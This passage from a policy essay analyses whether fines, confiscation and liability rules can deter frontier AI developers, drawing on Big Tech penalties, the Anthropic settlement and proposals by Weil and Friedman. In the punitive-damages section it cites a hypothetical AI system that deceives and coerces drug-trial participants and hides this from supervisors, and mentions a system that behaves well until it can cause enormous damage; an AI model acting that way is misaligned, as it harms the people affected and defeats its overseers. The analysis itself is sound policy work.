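| 2019 | Google: contracts for search advertising (EU) | €1.49 billion | $162 billion | 1% | annulled in 2024 |
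| 2019 | Facebook: breach of a 2012 privacy order (FTC) | $5 billion | $71 billion | 7% | settlement |
| 2023 | Meta: sending Europeans' data to the US (Ireland) | €1.2 billion | $135 billion | 1% | Meta appealed |
| 2025 | Apple: App Store rules (DMA) | €500 million | $416 billion | 0.1% | Apple appealed |
| 2025 | Meta: consent to personalised ads (DMA) | €200 million | $201 billion | 0.1% | Meta appealed |
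| 2025 | Google: advertising technology (EU) | €2.95 billion | $403 billion | 0.9% | Google appealed |
| 2025 | Anthropic: pirated books (US authors) | $1.5 billion | about $5 billion a year at the time | 30% | settlement |
| 2025 | X: misleading design and poor transparency (DSA) | €120 million | not public | unknown | X appealed |
| 2026 | Google: search and app store (DMA) | €890 million | $403 billion | 0.3% | open to appeal |
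| 2026 | Google: location data (EU) | €403 million | $403 billion | 0.1% | open to appeal |
| 2026 | Meta: child safety (most US states) | up to $17.1 billion | $201 billion | up to 8.5% | settlement |
| 2026 | Meta: false privacy statements (New Mexico) | $25 billion | $201 billion | 12% | Meta is appealing |

Companies often pay less than the amount first announced. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts Google's EU competition penalties at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades. The original fines add up to about €12.1 billion, so the courts have reduced the total by around 14%. *Big Tech's regulatory reckoning crosses the Atlantic* (Fischer, 2026) notes that courts cut a 2021 Italian fine against Amazon by about a third, and that part of Meta's child-safety settlement depends on whether other platforms join it.

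The New Mexico total came from counting violations. The jury multiplied 26 misleading statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). This produced more than 43 million violations at up to $5,000 each. Judge Francis Mathew found that the law would justify over $219 billion, then reduced the amount. A similar count in California's suit against OpenAI could reach $50 billion, which now looks less far-fetched.

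The count is also the weakest part of the judgment. Law professors told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta could challenge the count because the state never proved that particular people saw the statements, and that the total seemed to include the same people many times. Meta had argued for a penalty of no more than $3.45 billion. If it wins that argument on appeal, the penalty will fall by 86%.

### Why turnover is the wrong measure

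News reports usually compare a fine with the company's income. TechRadar's *Google will pay off its new €403M GDPR fine* passed on a calculation by Proton, which sells privacy software, that Google would need just 55 hours. (Proton was presumably counting only spare cash, because Google's parent company takes in that much revenue in about ten hours.)

Comparing a fine with a company's turnover shows whether the company can afford it, but whether the violation was profitable depends on how the fine compares with the gain. Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion saves $10 million by ignoring a rule and is fined $500 million. The fine is only 1% of its turnover but 50 times its gain. Firm A has the same turnover, but even a fine of 100% of turnover would be too small to deter it.

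By the basic inequality, a fine deters only if it is more than 1/p times the gain. Chopra pointed out in 2019 that an FTC fine on Google in 2012 was more than five times the company's unjust gains. TechFreedom puts the fine at $22.5 million, about 0.05% of Google's revenue. Although this was a tiny share of revenue, a fine of five times the gain deters a profit-seeking company whenever p is above 20%.

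Chopra asked whether the FTC could say the same of Facebook's $5 billion fine. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of Facebook's gain, but the company profited overall if the violations added more than $5 billion in profit. That is about 3% of the roughly $162 billion in revenue it earned from 2013 to 2018, after the order that it broke. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, called the violations "a direct result" of the company's advertising business, which makes a gain of that size plausible but doesn't prove it.

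The $25 billion New Mexico penalty equals nearly 90 years of Facebook's revenue from the state, based on about 1.4 million active users there and about $200 a year in revenue from each North American user. But the same statements reassured users everywhere, so Meta's gain from them was much larger than its New Mexico business.

### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's copyright case is the only one in the table in which a company paid for something it did to build AI models, and part of what the company gained is fairly easy to estimate. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission from the authors, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000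 books. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) in The Rio Times.

Anthropic's obvious gain was not having to pay for the books. At $30 each, the 480,000 books in the settlement would have cost about $14 million, so Anthropic paid roughly 100 times what it saved. Buying all seven million copies would have cost $210 million, a seventh of the settlement. On either figure, the penalty would deter a company that only wanted to save money if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 14%.

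A company in a race also gains time by using pirated copies. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books, so it could have obtained its data legally but more slowly. Investors valued it at $183 billion in the month of the settlement. If the head start had raised that valuation by 0.8%, the gain would have matched the $1.5 billion settlement. In terms of the formula g = Δq × W + m, the settlement was far larger than m but may have been smaller than Δq × W. Outsiders can't tell how much the pirated copies sped Anthropic up.

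The plaintiffs settled for 2% of the maximum damages Anthropic could have faced. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, which comes to $72 billion for 480,000 books. That is close to the $80 billion needed to deter Firm A, under a law that was not written with AI in mind. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

### What share prices can show

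Investors sometimes seem to welcome record fines. MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook's share price rose when news of the $5 billion penalty leaked. In the New Mexico case, the state's lawyers argued that Meta would change only if the penalty was large enough to move its share price. Meta's shares rose about 2% after the ruling and closed up 0.47%, according to *A New Mexico Judge Just Hit Meta With a $25 Billion Penalty* (Ehsan, 2026).

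The share price reactions don't show that the penalties were harmless, because share prices respond only to news. Facebook had told investors three months earlier to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. In the New Mexico case, the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion. If investors expected a $35 billion penalty with a 40% chance of surviving an appeal, their expected loss would have been $14 billion. A ruling of $25 billion would lower that to $10 billion at the same odds, so Meta's market value should rise by $4 billion, even though its expected loss would still be $10 billion more than if the state had never sued.

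Other news can easily hide the effect too. Meta reported its quarterly earnings on the same day as the ruling. Even if the whole $25 billion had surprised investors, it was little more than 1% of Meta's value of nearly $2 trillion, and large technology shares often move that much in a day. It is also hard to tell what caused the half-percent fall that Fortune (2026) reported after a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million in a separate child-safety case. The fall was worth about $7 billion, many times the payment. Investors may have worried more about the product changes the court also ordered, or the fall may have been unrelated to the case.

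Economists reduce this noise by averaging the reactions to hundreds of announcements. They can also look for reputational penalties, which are losses beyond fines and legal costs that occur because customers, investors or suppliers no longer trust the company. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large.

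Polluters lost much less than companies that misled investors. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies' shares fell on news of a violation, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. The usual explanation is that pollution mostly harms people the company doesn't do business with, while misleading investors harms people it needs to deal with again.

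If a safety violation damaged Firm A's reputation as much as false accounts do, a legal penalty of about $9.4 billion would bring a further loss of about $70.6 billion, for a total of $80 billion. If the violation is more like pollution, the fine would have to make up nearly all of the $80 billion. A secret training run that endangers the public looks more like pollution. A concealed security failure could be closer to fraud, because business customers trust AI developers with their data. However, the 7.5 ratio of reputational loss to legal penalty comes from much smaller penalties and would probably not hold at this scale.

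### What the companies did next

Google's record is the best evidence for the critics. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Google lost every appeal. In 2026 the Commission fined it again, with €460 million of the total for favouring Google's own services, including shopping, in search results (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The newer law is stricter, so the two violations are not identical, but the first fine did not end the practice.

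Facebook incurred the 2019 penalty by breaking the FTC's 2012 order, and in 2023 the FTC accused it of breaking the new order too. Judge Mathew's findings suggest that a company's promises can mean little without outside checks. Facebook promised to investigate other apps thoroughly after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on up to 87 million users. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge found the investigation "willfully ineffective", partly because senior leaders wanted to keep costs down.

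But companies do change their products, especially when they face a deadline. Apple changed its App Store terms in June 2025, just as the Commission's 60-day deadline expired. Google also got 60 days in July 2026, after which it risked periodic penalties of up to 5% of its revenue (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*). The law applies that percentage to average daily turnover, so the maximum is about $55 million a day. At that rate, Google would owe as much as the original fine in under three weeks. The Commission said Google was already making good progress through planned changes (Crofts, 2026, *Google fined €890 million for breaking EU ‘gatekeeper’ rules*).

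Some companies respond by withholding products. Apple has kept certain iPhone features out of the EU and blames the DMA. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could no longer send data to the United States. In 2023 Ireland's regulator imposed the €1.2 billion fine and ordered Meta to stop the transfers. Before the deadline, a new agreement between the EU and the United States made them legal again, so Meta never had to decide whether to withdraw.

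### The fine and the order

Most of these penalties came with an order to change something, so it is hard to tell whether the fine caused the changes that followed. Meta's statements suggest that the order is often the greater threat. A few months after its €200 million DMA fine, Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes to its advertising could have "a significant negative impact" on European revenue. It didn't list the fine as a comparable danger. If Meta earned $40 billion a year in Europe, losing 1% of that would cost it $400 million a year, more than the one-time fine. Meta (2026) later told investors that it had agreed on changes with the Commission.

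The FTC's settlement with Facebook also required a new privacy structure inside the company. Meta said in 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, which is more than the fine, though that figure probably includes work it would have done anyway.

Facebook may have preferred a large fine to other sanctions. In The Regulatory Review's *Lessons from the FTC's Facebook Saga* (2022), Chopra wrote that a senior official had largely admitted that the commissioners gave up seeking testimony and documents from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in exchange for a higher fine. KQED reported that FTC officials defended the deal by arguing that a court would have awarded less than $5 billion. These accounts can both be true, but if Chopra is right, the fine was a record partly because Facebook wanted to keep Zuckerberg from having to testify and hand over documents.

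Google's Android case comes closer to a natural experiment, because Russia also punished Google for tying its apps to Android phones. The Russian fine was about $8 million, less than 0.2% of the European one, but Russia also made Google let users pick another search engine. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, found that Google's share of searches then fell by less than one percentage point in Europe and by considerably more in Russia. The comparison is imperfect because Russia already had a strong rival in Yandex, but the size of the fine clearly did not determine the result.

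Recent American cases rely heavily on court orders. In New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty to punish past conduct. The judge later added $567 million, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares to paying for an environmental clean-up. The court also ordered five years of supervised reforms, according to the state's announcement, *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*.

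The larger settlement with other states includes a two-hour daily limit for children across Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and regular checks by an independent auditor (Alaska Department of Law, *Acting Alaska Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement*, 2026). If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit drops to one hour on each platform. A similar clause could be useful for AI developers, who also fear that a rival will gain from their restraint. It is too early to know whether any of these changes protects children.

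### Studies of many companies

A few famous cases cannot show what fines do in general, because we don't know how the companies would have behaved without the fines. *What Works?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 58 studies of corporate deterrence by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to find out. It extended the review behind the US Justice Department's "ineffective" rating and again found that punitive sanctions alone had no reliable effect. Combinations of measures produced the clearest reductions in offending, and the researchers thought regular inspections together with some cooperation or education were most promising.

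Research on pollution gives much stronger support for fines. In their review *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduce violations, both at the plants that regulators punish and at others nearby. One study they discuss, by Shimshack and Ward, examined water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. After a state fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds over the following year, with the other mills responding almost as strongly as the fined one. Sanctions without a fine, such as warnings, had no detectable effect.

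These fines were tiny compared with those on Google or Meta, so their size can hardly explain the result. Shimshack and Ward argue that a fine changes what other companies believe about the regulator. In terms of the inequality, the mills raised their estimate of p. They already had to measure and report their discharges, so a regulator could usually see a violation and only had to decide whether to act.

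Study design helps to reconcile the two sets of findings. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis are cross-sectional, like those in the earlier review, so they could miss a real effect. Shimshack and Ward used a stronger design, following the same mills before and after a fine. Their result may still depend on mills being well monitored, which most corporate offenders are not.

### Where AI developers resemble these companies

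The largest frontier AI developers are the same technology firms that have faced record fines. Meta took $2.4 billion in legal charges in the second quarter of 2026 and expected revenue of $61 billion to $64 billion in the third (Meta, 2026). A developer growing this fast can absorb a fine that would have looked enormous a few years earlier. A younger company can do so too, since Anthropic paid 30% of a year's revenue and its value kept rising.

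The comparison fails because the gains may arrive at different times. Google earned money from its shopping service year after year, so the Commission could still reduce the benefit by ordering a change long after the violation began. A developer that breaks a rule to win a race may get most of its gain at once. An order to change its conduct would then come too late, unless it also took away what the violation had produced, for instance by requiring the company to delete a model.

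AI safety rules also lack the conditions that made small fines effective against paper mills. There were many mills, they reported their discharges regularly, and a fine against one deterred the others. There are few frontier developers, and their most dangerous violations are mostly hidden. A first fine under the AI Act could still change what developers believe about the Commission, even if it were far below $80 billion. It would probably have the most effect on violations that outsiders can already see.

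## Limited liability and firms that cannot pay

Google and Meta could afford every fine they have received so far. Firm B has no revenue and could not pay even $1 billion, let alone the $80 billion needed to deter it. Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay does not deter it any further.

The company's owners are not liable for the rest, because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares in Firm A can lose at most $1,000, even if the firm does $1 trillion of damage. Without this protection, few people would buy shares in companies they can't watch closely. A parent company generally has the same protection against the debts of its subsidiaries, as Akey and Appel (2020) explain in *The Limits of Limited Liability*.

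### Accidents that cost more than the company is worth

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court could order. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident with a liability of $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000. A company therefore takes only as much care as it would if the harm could not exceed its assets.

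Suppose Firm A has broken the safety rule, is now worth $220 billion, and could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. For $5 billion, it can lower the chance of that accident from 3% to 2%. This saves the public $10 billion on average, twice what the precaution costs. But Firm A can lose only $220 billion, so it saves just $2.2 billion on average and won't spend the $5 billion.

Shavell also showed that such companies may enter businesses they should stay out of. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Large companies sometimes fail to pay too. Akey and Appel mention the US Environmental Protection Agency's clean-up claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of the money.

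The calculation above assumes strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took too little care. If the $5 billion precaution counts as proper care, Firm A avoids all liability by taking it. That saves the firm 3% of $220 billion, or $6.6 billion, so it takes the precaution. A firm worth $20 billion would save only $0.6 billion and would still refuse. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what proper care is, which nobody has settled for frontier AI.

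Neither rule helps if the accident would ruin the company anyway. If a $1 trillion disaster would leave Firm A worthless before anyone sued, its owners would have nothing more to lose from a lawsuit.

### Taking the whole company

The state can punish a deliberate violation before any harm occurs, which it cannot do with an accident. The most the firm can lose is the whole company, however large the possible harm.

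Let V be what the firm is worth if it complies. If it violates, it is worth V + g, and the state confiscates all of this with probability p. The owners then keep (1 − p) × (V + g) on average, compared with V if the firm complies. Confiscation therefore deters when

p > g / (V + g)

For Firm A this is 20 / 220, or about 9%. At the assumed probability of 25%, confiscation would cost the firm $55 billion on average, more than the $20 billion it gains. Firm A can therefore be deterred if the law allows a large enough penalty.

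Firm B is worth nothing if it complies, so the fraction is 20 / 20, or 100%. Even if the authority punished 99 violations in 100, Firm B would have an expected value of $200 million if it violated.

The table shows the sanction probability needed for other firms that would gain $20 billion.

| Worth of the firm if it complies | Confiscation deters if p is above |
| --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 2% |
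| $200 billion (Firm A) | 9% |
| $60 billion | 25% |
| $20 billion | 50% |
| $1 billion | 95% |
| $0 (Firm B) | 100%, so never |

These figures assume that the state can take the firm's expected worth. It can do so while the race is still open, because investors will pay for a chance of winning. After the race, Firm A is worth either $1 trillion or nothing, so it can pay an $80 billion fine only if it wins. The expected cost of that fine is then 25% × 22% × $80 billion, or $4.4 billion. The fine would have to exceed $364 billion to deter Firm A and $4 trillion, four times the prize, to deter Firm B.

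### Start-ups, subsidiaries and shell companies

Start-ups are hard to deter because most of their value may depend on the violation. An established developer can end up in the same position if it falls behind. If Firm A's chance of winning without the violation dropped from 20% to 1%, the firm would be worth $10 billion, and confiscation would deter it only if p were above 67%.

Firms seem to pollute more as they run out of money. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they released pollutants into water above their permitted limits rose by 50%, then returned to its earlier level after they filed. In *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, Cohn and Deryugina (2018) found that firms have more spills when their cash flow is low or has recently been low. Spills did not predict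 low cash flow later, which suggests that the lack of money leads to spills rather than the reverse.

These firms may have put off repairs because they were short of cash, not because they had calculated that they had nothing to lose. A larger fine would do little to prevent such delays.

A rich company can also make itself hard to punish by putting its risky work in a subsidiary. Suppose Firm A gives a subsidiary $1 billion to train a model in secret, and the subsidiary then transfers the model to Firm A. If the authority can penalize only the subsidiary, Firm A risks $1 billion to gain $20 billion. It would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

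The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*. The court held that a parent company is liable as the operator of a polluted site only if it ran the site itself. Courts in some regions had held parents liable more broadly, so the ruling gave parents new protection there and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions and found that, over the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection.

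Those plants did not produce more or employ more people, but they made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. The increase in pollution was concentrated at the subsidiaries least able to pay, as Shavell's theory predicts. The increase was modest, probably because parents had only ever been exposed to the debts of subsidiaries that failed.

A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, can protect its owner by hiding who is responsible and by having no assets worth seizing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had treated escaping detection and being unable to pay as the same problem. A higher fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but it is useless against a company with no money.

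These arrangements have drawbacks for the company that uses them. As *Liability and organizational choice* explains, a nearly insolvent contractor has little reason to be careful, and its accidents may cost the client more than the client saves. Firm A's contractor, for example, might let a rival steal the model. A frontier training run also needs so many chips and engineers that the parent would probably have to run it directly, and the parent would then be liable even under the *Bestfoods* standard.

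### The deterrence trap

The legal scholar John Coffee described the limit on corporate fines in *No Soul to Damn* (1981), five years before Shavell's paper, and called it the "deterrence trap". In his example, a company with $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of punishment is 8%, the fine has to be $12.5 million to deter the company, which is more than it has. No fine can deter it if the chance is below 10%. That threshold would be 9% if Coffee had counted the illegal gain among the things the state could take. Firm A is the same company made 20,000 times larger.

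Coffee thought a chance of being caught below 10% was realistic for safety violations, which are easier to conceal than price fixing. At the 5% chance calculated earlier for a secret four-month training run, Firm A would expect to gain $20 billion and lose $11 billion from confiscation, so even losing the whole company would not deter it.

Authorities also hesitate to impose ruinous fines because other people end up paying. In Coffee's words, "when the corporation catches a cold, someone else sneezes." Shareholders lose first, then the company's banks and bondholders. Employees may lose their jobs, though few of them had anything to do with the crime. If competition is weak, the company may also recover some of the fine by raising prices.

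He described how a company could use this. If it expects a $25 million fine, it can warn politicians, unions and local leaders that it may have to close its plants, and they will put pressure on the judge. Courts had already long been lenient. After a price-fixing conspiracy among makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average company paid a fine of $16,550.

Firm A would have an even stronger case for leniency if hospitals and banks relied on its models. Suppose the authority would impose an $80 billion fine in 75% of proven cases but would confiscate the company in only 25% of them. Replacing the fine with confiscation would lower the overall probability of a sanction from 25% to about 8%. That is below the 9% needed, so the threat of confiscation would not deter Firm A.

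An accusation alone can do great damage when the possible penalty is enormous. Coffee discussed makers of cardboard boxes that prosecutors indicted for price fixing in 1978. Most of those sued in the private lawsuits that followed settled, for an estimated total of $310 million. Two of the largest, Continental Group and Mead, denied the criminal charges and were acquitted. The smaller companies may have been just as innocent but unable to wait, because banks are reluctant to lend to a company that might soon owe a ruinous sum. A start-up that depends on new investment every year would be in an even worse position.

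These reasons justify caution about ruinous penalties but don't rule them out. Shareholders would have profited from the violation if it had succeeded, so it is hard to call their loss unfair. Losses to creditors can also be useful. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, studied a 2008 ruling against Apex Oil that made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy. Creditors could then lose money because of a company's pollution. Bond prices fell and loans became more expensive, which suggests that lenders had noticed the risk. The ruling also gave them a new reason to press companies near bankruptcy to pollute less.

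The state could also protect jobs by selling a confiscated company as a working business. This would be harder with an AI developer, because much of its value is in what its staff know. Trout notes that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave. If the state confiscated Firm A, its best researchers might start a new company. The shareholders would still lose everything, but the people who had carried out the violation might lose much less.

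Punishing executives personally avoids some of these problems, since they can go to prison. But Coffee (2022) considers it contrary to American legal tradition to hold them liable for what others in the company did. Prosecutors would have to prove that each executive took part.

### Fear of going out of business

Shavell's model counts only the assets a company has today, but owners also lose its future profits if it goes bankrupt. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017), whose work Trout summarises, showed that the prospect of this loss can make a company either more or less careful than Shavell's model predicts.

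Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and expects $20 billion in future profits. An accident would cause $5 billion of harm to the public and bankrupt the developer. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves the public $50 million on average. If the owners cared only about current assets, the precaution would be worth $10 million to them. But bankruptcy would also cost them the future profits, for a total loss of $21 billion, so the precaution is worth $210 million to them, and they may spend several times its value to the public.

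The result reverses if the company is more likely to fail because of poor profits. Suppose the same precaution delays the developer's next model, which raises the chance of running out of money by two percentage points. That costs the owners $420 million on average. They would refuse the precaution even if it cost nothing to implement, so the company takes less care than in Shavell's model.

Trout thinks AI start-ups are mostly in the second position. They spend money quickly and lose their investors if they fall behind, whereas a catastrophic lawsuit is a remote possibility. This seems right for Firm B. It matters less for Firm A's decision about confiscation, since its $220 billion already includes its future profits. Evans and Gilpatric also assumed that a company's profits usually fall near a single typical level. They acknowledged that this may not hold for a company making a major launch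 that either succeeds or fails, which fairly describes a company racing to build transformative AI.

Penalties on a company can also fail to deter managers who fear for their own jobs. In an example from Coffee, a crime carries a 40% chance of getting the company punished, but obeying the law carries a 50% chance that the manager will miss a profit target and be dismissed. The manager may commit the crime even though it is a terrible risk for the company. Similarly, a team leader at Firm A who expects to be replaced if the next model is late might fear that at least as much as confiscation of the company.

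### Whether frontier developers could pay

In 2025, Trout asked which frontier developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it, with net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because they owned little that a court could sell apart from algorithms and a brand. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they would have needed to raise money from investors who might have pulled out.

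Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but it is now worth over $1 trillion, so a $20 billion fine would be less than 2% of its value. Anthropic might even be able to raise $80 billion, since Google planned to raise that much for its own expansion. But investors who buy shares to fund new computers expect a return, and they would get none from paying a fine. If a scandal drove away Anthropic's customers, the suppliers it owes for computing power would also compete with the state for its remaining assets.

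Smaller developers remain hard to punish. Mistral was worth about $6 billion in Trout's figures. If a company of that size could gain $20 billion from a violation, the threat of confiscation would deter it only if confiscation were more than 77% likely.

Trout used to think inability to pay was the industry's main problem, but he concluded, to his surprise, that other pressures matter more, especially the race between developers. He doesn't think Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. That is plausible, but a 25% chance of losing $80 billion is much more frightening than having to hold it in reserve, and a 25% chance of losing the company is more frightening still.

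### Expected rescue by the state

A developer may also expect the government to bail it out. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse, so companies in that industry take risks whose full cost they don't expect to bear. Economists call this "charity hazard". Trout argues that American administrations of both parties increasingly see frontier AI as vital to the economy and national security.

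The prospect of a government rescue weakens even the threat of confiscation. If Firm A thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would step in and leave its owners no worse off, the sanction probability needed to deter it doubles to 18%. At the assumed sanction probability of 25%, confiscation no longer deters the firm once it puts the chance of rescue above 64%. Firm B can't expect the same help, because few people would notice if it closed.

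The government could help a developer without giving it cash, by offering cheap loans or large contracts, or by paying for the emergency response to an accident. If a deliberate violation had not yet harmed anyone, the government could agree to a smaller fine. In 1981, shortly after the United States rescued the carmaker Chrysler to protect jobs, Coffee thought it would be inconsistent for the government to fine Ford so heavily that its plants closed.

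But a rescue is far from certain. Trout found that the companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill seem to have received little lasting help, although they relied on the government's emergency services. A serious AI accident might lead to harsh new regulation instead of a bailout. The government could also keep Firm A's models running under new owners and let the existing shareholders lose everything. Such a rescue would protect customers and most employees without weakening deterrence, as long as shareholders expected it.

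## Proposals to make developers answer for more than they can pay

If Firm A breaks a rule, its owners can lose at most the $220 billion that the firm is then worth, however much harm the firm risks. The limit for Firm B's owners is $20 billion. Legal scholars have proposed several ways around this limit, but most were thinking of accidents, so it is less clear how their proposals would affect a developer that breaks a rule on purpose.

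### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Suing after such a disaster would be pointless, because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts might no longer function. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes smaller injuries in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would pay the victims this extra sum, on top of their compensation, to cover the larger risk.

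In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each another $20 million.

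Some injuries are more alarming than others. A system that deceives its supervisors is probably more dangerous than one that misreads a dose. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system.
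- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer could expect to cause.
- EP, an elasticity, measures how far the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions prevent this kind of injury. If halving the injuries also halves the risk, EP is 1. If it lowers the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

Suppose deception harmed only half of the 100 participants (EP = 1) and misread doses harmed the rest (EP = 0.2), so that EA is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The total would still be $2 billion, but most of it would go to the people whose injuries revealed the greater danger.

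A developer could try to avoid these payments by preventing small accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe alone. Weil conceded in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his proposal might strongly encourage this, and said the formula should therefore give a lot of weight to elasticity. Another safeguard is that CT is the harm a developer could expect beforehand. If the developer halves the chance of a small accident, CT halves and the damages after any accident double. The developer therefore pays as much on average as before, unless it eliminates small accidents altogether.

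The drug trial example lacks this safeguard because it treats the accident as certain. If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer's expected payment was $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and making the accident half as likely would have halved that payment. The court would have to award $20 billion to charge for the whole risk, or $200 billion if the chance was 1%. The larger award is nearly everything Firm A is worth, so the original problem returns. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil also accepts that his proposal fails for dangers that are unlikely to produce a small accident first. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would be one such danger.

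American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in these cases. Judges also worry that very large awards violate the constitutional right to due process, and are reluctant to allow punitive damages that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial the multiple is 200, and it would be 2,000 if the court adjusted for a 10% chance of the accident.

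Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, but a legislature cannot override a constitutional limit. Plaintiffs might do better to argue that judges should compare the award with the $2 billion of harm that the developer risked, not the $10 million that resulted. Judges would then have to trust a jury's estimate of N. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to vary so much that developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. By his own rule, however, the jury may use that knowledge only to decide which dangers to examine, not to raise their probability, because the developer did not yet know about the accident.

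### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay for all the damage it causes, the other developers should pay the rest. If a firm worth $220 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its rivals would owe the remaining $780 billion. American states already do something similar with insurance companies, which help pay a competitor's claims when it fails.

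Each rival's share would depend on its risk, as measured by a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman compares this to how the US government charges banks for deposit insurance. A developer that accounted for 30% of the rivals' total risk would pay $234 billion.

The main advantage is that rivals would have a reason to watch each other. Suppose again that Firm A could spend $5 billion to lower the chance of this accident from 3% to 2%. It refuses because the precaution would save it only $2.2 billion on average. But the precaution would also save its rivals an average of $7.8 billion (1% of $780 billion), so they could pay Firm A the missing $2.8 billion and still come out $5 billion ahead.

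In practice, developers would be more likely to agree on common safety standards and outside audits, or to set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done. They would also have a reason to share safety research, which they otherwise have little incentive to fund because competitors can copy it. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to make such cooperation easier.

Rivals understand the technology better than any regulator, so this could work well for dangers they can see. But Firm A would have to let competitors examine its most valuable secrets, and those competitors would need $780 billion between them. The formula is also based on computing power and revenue, so a careful developer would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size.

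A further objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. Friedman's simplest remedy is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has nothing left. That developer's own incentives do not change, since it still loses everything it has and no more, so any extra safety has to come from pressure by its rivals.

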